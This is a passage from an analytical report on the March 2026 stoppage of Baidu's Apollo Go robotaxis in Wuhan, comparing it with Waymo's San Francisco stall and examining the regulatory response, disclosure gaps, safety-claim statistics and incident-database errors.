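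Some elevated roads have no hard shoulder, so a car there would have to drive on to the next exit. A few minutes of ordinary driving by software that had been driving all evening seems less risky than leaving passengers in the fast lane for an hour or more, although remote staff could not help if the car met something confusing on the way. A designer might also want every car to stop at once in case the backend failure was a sign of something worse, such as a cyberattack. On the evidence so far, the designers had probably programmed the cars to stop, which was a bad rule for those roads.

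### Waymo's San Francisco stoppage

The insiders cited a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco that had caused robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo to stall. They described this as the same kind of minimal-risk stop and said local rules require Level 4 cars to behave this way.

Waymo gave a different account. The power cut had put out the traffic lights, and Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to ACS, the company said the "sheer scale" of the outage left some cars stationary for too long. Tech Brew reports that the cars can handle a dead signal alone but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before they proceed. With signals out across the city and the mobile network down too, many cars sent requests at once and waited at junctions for replies that came late or not at all.

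In both cities, self-driving cars got stuck when remote help was unavailable. The trigger in San Francisco was visible to everybody and outside Waymo's control, whereas no outside trigger has come to light in Wuhan. Drivers already expect to slow down at a dead traffic light, and Gizmodo noted that the Waymo cars were moving slowly around darkened junctions, while some of Baidu's stopped on busy highways.

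The San Francisco stoppage still blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which puts Waymo's fleet there at between 800 and 1,000 cars. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that emergency workers were having to move the cars themselves and had become "a default roadside assistance". Wuhan's traffic police faced much the same problem four weeks later.

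Waymo has since changed its software, but better rules for dead traffic lights do not help when a car's battery is flat. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours.

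## What the authorities did and what was disclosed

Two days after the Wuhan outage, the city's transport bureau promised to publish what its investigation found, but eight months later it does not appear to have done so.

### The suspension and the promised findings

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April 2026 that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan. The traffic police were still investigating the cause. On 2 April, transport bureau staff told reporters that they had started looking for the root cause and were pressing the company to make corrections. 金融科技日报 reported that both would later be made public in an official notice.

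It is unclear who ordered the suspension. Customer service named no authority, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources said only that the service was suspended while local authorities investigated. If the city gave the order, it presumably also set conditions for restarting, but none have been reported.

The stoppage spread to other cities. In late June, 王 found that Apollo Go's app still offered no service in Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou and Jiaxing, while Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen were back to normal. The app still listed Wuhan as an open city. Users could choose a pick-up point and request a ride, but then saw a message that no cars were free. Customer service gave much the same answer, so someone who had missed the news might not have realized that service was suspended across the city.

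### The freeze on new permits

On 29 April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 cars because of the outage. Without new permits, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start test projects or expand to another city. They could keep running the cars they already had, and Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were operating normally.

Bloomberg's sources also described a meeting earlier that month between three government agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and officials from cities with robotaxis. The agencies told the cities to carry out a full review and tighten safety monitoring.

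The meeting is better documented than the permit freeze. Reuters reported the order for local self-inspections as fact, but could not immediately verify that permits had stopped. The ministries did not respond to either news agency. Caixin later reported industry-wide self-checks and slower expansion at several robotaxi companies, according to 虎嗅网. A permit freeze would slow expansion, but the self-checks alone might also do so.

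By July, some cities were issuing permits again, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, which cites The Straits Times and its unnamed sources. Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving software, received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. The freeze therefore lasted at most about three months in those cities. Its start and end are known only from anonymous sources, and the ministries do not appear to have published what a company had to prove to get a permit.

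### Apollo Go's return to Wuhan

On 3 August, 凤凰网 reported that people could hail Apollo Go cars again in the Wuhan Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. Apollo Go had not announced the return. Users in the development zone completed rides, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. Industry insiders told 金融科技日报 that this was a small, tentative restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded centre.

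In November, Wuhan officials told a resident that Apollo Go was conducting road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot, 虎嗅网 reported. That is hard to reconcile with the August rides. The cars may have been carrying passengers as part of the tests, or Apollo Go may have withdrawn the service again. The first explanation seems more likely, because 虎嗅网 reported in the same article that operations had gradually resumed in some areas. Baidu did not mention Wuhan when it described its robotaxi progress in its third-quarter results.

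Neither the transport bureau nor Baidu appears to have published a finding on the cause by early December 2026. In September, 金融科技日报 noted that Apollo Go had not disclosed what it had corrected either. The 虎嗅网 article of 27 November refers to months of corrections but gives no cause. The city may well have received a private explanation, since letting the cars back on the road without one would have been reckless.

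### The mandatory safety standard

Work on the national standard for automated driving systems began before the outage. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft for comment in February 2026, and the drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June. By August, China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described it as the new standard.

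The proposed standard requires a car that loses its connection to cope using its onboard systems. More generally, Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposal, says the system must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and attentive human driver" in safety. A competent driver whose phone lost its signal on an elevated road would keep driving. If a lost connection was all that happened in Wuhan, cars that stopped in the fast lane would have trouble meeting that test.

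Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a manoeuvre in which a Level 3 car whose driver fails to respond moves to a place where it does not hinder traffic and then stops. If the final standard defines a safe stop the same way for Level 4 cars, stopping in a live lane would be acceptable only when the car could not go any further.

王 reports that companies will have to submit their risk analysis and fault-handling rules, and show verifiably that the system copes with abnormal conditions. China Daily adds that they must run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment. For Apollo Go, an obvious test would be to cut the connection to one car on an elevated road, and then to many cars at once.

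The February draft had a start date of 1 July 2027, according to the summary attached to Caixin Global's article, although the final version may have changed it. The draft also required a system that stores data about automated driving. This data would help investigators reconstruct a failure, but a requirement to store it is not a requirement to publish it.

### The draft Road Traffic Safety Law

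China's legislature began considering a revised Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. The draft has a chapter on automated vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). If a car broke a traffic rule while its automated driving was switched on, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation. A company that believed the violation was unrelated to automated driving would have to prove it.

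This rule covers traffic violations, not compensation for injured people. The draft holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations, while existing local rules generally hold the owner or operator liable when nobody is driving, as The Standard explained after the robotaxi fell into the pit. In a robotaxi service, the manufacturer and the operator may be different companies. This would matter in a case like the crash of Hello's car in Zhuzhou, where outsiders could not establish who had built the vehicle.

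According to the *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, an unofficial guide to the draft, Article 98 covers police retrieval of data after a crash and companies' duty to cooperate. Article 101 provides for a joint risk assessment that can lead to a suspension, a ban or a recall.

Article 98 would have been useful after the Wuhan pedestrian collision, when the main unknown was what the car had detected. It is less relevant to the outage, because most of the stopped cars did not crash. Article 101 looks more suitable for a fault that disables part of a fleet. As the guide summarises them, neither article requires the authorities to publish their conclusions.

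The legislature invited public comments on the draft until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft appears to be still waiting for its second reading. NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, expected the draft to pass after three readings in its preview *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). Article 103 leaves the details of compliance testing and of handling violations to later rules.

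### User terms and lawsuits

On 18 August, while the cars were reappearing in Wuhan, Apollo Go updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they order. The notice lists network failure as a known risk, describes the technology as still being tested and verified, and says the company cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong. 金融科技日报 reports that ordering a ride counts as accepting these risks voluntarily.

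The notice is franker than Baidu's marketing, but it probably protects the company less than it appears to. China's Civil Code voids contract terms that exclude liability for physically injuring the other party. The notice also cannot bind people who never ordered a ride, such as a driver who runs into a stopped robotaxi.

On 23 July, Apollo Go's legal department also announced a lawsuit over rumours spread in recordings, which linked its cars to missing people and played on nationalist feeling by misrepresenting the company's origins, according to 凤凰网. Apollo Go had complained about similar recordings in June 2025, saying their timing and format pointed to an organised smear campaign. In late August it announced another lawsuit, over a video about its "top ten shareholders" and claims that foreign capital controlled it, DoNews reported.

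There is no evidence for the missing-persons story, and Baidu has good reason to fight it. But neither lawsuit concerns why the cars stopped. Baidu's legal department responded publicly to rumours the same summer that the company did not answer reporters' questions about its corrections in Wuhan.

### How much was disclosed about each incident

The table covers what the authorities and Baidu are known to have made public by early December 2026.

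| Incident | Official report | Stated cause | Vehicle data | Announced fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan collision, July 2024 | None found | Baidu: the pedestrian crossed on red | None | None |
| Chongqing pit fall, August 2025 | None found | None | None | None |
| Wuhan outage, March 2026 | Short police briefing; the promised findings have not appeared | Police: suspected system failure. Baidu: none, though its agents blamed the network | None | Corrections made, but no details |

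The only cause Baidu has formally given was the behaviour of someone outside the car. Cars that returned to service in other cities have safety cards and new paintwork, but neither would keep a car moving when its connection fails.

### "No liability accident" in 100 million kilometres

After the Chongqing pit fall, Baidu claimed to have gone 100 million kilometres without a liability accident. The claim depends on what Baidu counts as a liability accident, which The Standard's report does not define. Baidu might exclude cases in which Apollo Go bore only a minor share of the blame.

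All three of the best-known incidents could be consistent with a record of zero liability accidents. In the Wuhan collision, the pedestrian may have taken the blame. The fall into a pit injured nobody and involved no other road user, so there may have been no ruling on liability. During the outage, other drivers ran into stationary robotaxis from behind, and police often blame the driver behind in such crashes.

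Even a true count of zero events is consistent with a rate above zero. If events happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in D kilometres is e^(−rD). The highest rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent, which is roughly 3/D.

If Apollo Go had zero events of some kind over the 240 million driverless kilometres that Baidu had reported by August 2026, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 240 million, or 1.25 per 100 million kilometres. For the 100 million kilometres in Baidu's 2025 statement, the limit would be 3 per 100 million. The zero is hypothetical, since Baidu has not published such a count.

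A limit that low would be excellent for minor collisions but not for deaths, which occur on American roads at a rate of roughly 0.8 per 100 million kilometres. Even zero deaths over Apollo Go's driverless distance would not be enough to show that a fleet was safer than that.

### Robin Li's "10 times" claim

On 17 November 2026, Robin Li told the APEC CEO Summit, a business meeting in Shenzhen, that robotaxis were about 10 times safer than human drivers. Gasgoo's headline applies the figure to Apollo Go's own record, but the article's text applies it to robotaxis in general, in which case it might rest partly on other companies' data. Gasgoo does not define "safer" or give the figures behind the comparison. In its results the day before, Baidu referred only to "an excellent safety record".

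If Li meant deaths, Apollo Go cannot have driven far enough to show it. A tenth of the American rate is 0.08 deaths per 100 million kilometres. A fleet would need to drive about 3.75 billion kilometres without a death to establish a rate that low by the same method, nearly ten times Apollo Go's total distance. Chinese city streets have a different death rate from American roads as a whole, but the fleet would probably still need to drive billions of kilometres.

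If Li meant injuries, the claim would be much easier to test. Assume that human drivers on the same streets cause 50 injury crashes per 100 million kilometres. They would cause about 120 over Apollo Go's driverless distance, and a fleet ten times safer would cause about 12. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. Baidu should already have the figures for its own fleet and could publish them.

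A fair comparison would also need human drivers on similar roads at similar speeds, and the same definition of a crash. People often settle minor collisions without telling the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. A crash rate would also largely miss the outage, which trapped people in traffic without injuring them.

### Crash reporting in the United States

In the United States, outsiders can check more of what robotaxi companies claim. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes data from those reports. Companies can ask the agency to withhold parts they consider confidential, and the agency relaxed some of the requirements in 2025, but researchers can still find crashes that news outlets didn't cover.

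Baidu has offered only a ratio, while Waymo publishes its driverless distance and its crash counts by severity, next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo chose that comparison itself, but critics have the definitions and numbers they need to dispute it.

Recall notices are another source of information, because they have to describe the defect, the vehicles affected and the planned remedy. Those details are most of what is missing from the public account of the Wuhan outage. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars after two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo has issued more recalls since.

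The American system also has a gap, because its reporting order covers crashes. It would have captured the rear-end collisions in Wuhan, but not the dozens of robotaxis stopped in traffic. Regulators have started to pay attention to that problem. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, sent developers a letter about how their cars interact with emergency workers, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill that would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards.

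### The limits of incident databases

China has no equivalent of the federal crash data, so people looking for a list of Apollo Go's incidents may turn to databases built from news reports. These are useful for finding articles but poor for counting accidents, because a crash that no journalist covered would probably not appear. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the outage and one for the pedestrian collision, but these numbers reflect what its contributors submitted and are a poor measure of how serious the events were.

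An entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, combines the minor Wuhan collision with a fatal crash involving an Aito, a brand of car that owners drive themselves. The entry is titled *Fatal braking failure sparks safety concerns for China’s Wuhan robotaxi fleet*, and its AI-generated summary attributes both crashes to the Aito's automatic braking. Anyone counting entries by title would wrongly count a death as caused by Wuhan's robotaxis.

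Another entry, OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform*, is filed under 25 August, when the draft law had its first reading, instead of 31 March, so the same outage could be counted twice by mistake. According to the entry, the outage led the authorities to propose the law. The outage may have influenced the text, but work on revising the law began years earlier. NPC Observer notes that government agencies had sought comments on revisions in 2015 and 2021, and that the 2021 version already had a provision on automated driving.

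Lists in the press have similar weaknesses. 金融科技日报 includes a suspension of Apollo Go's service in August 2024 because of a map fault. Cao's report at the time did not mention a suspension. Without Baidu's operating records, it is hard to tell whether the later article is correct.
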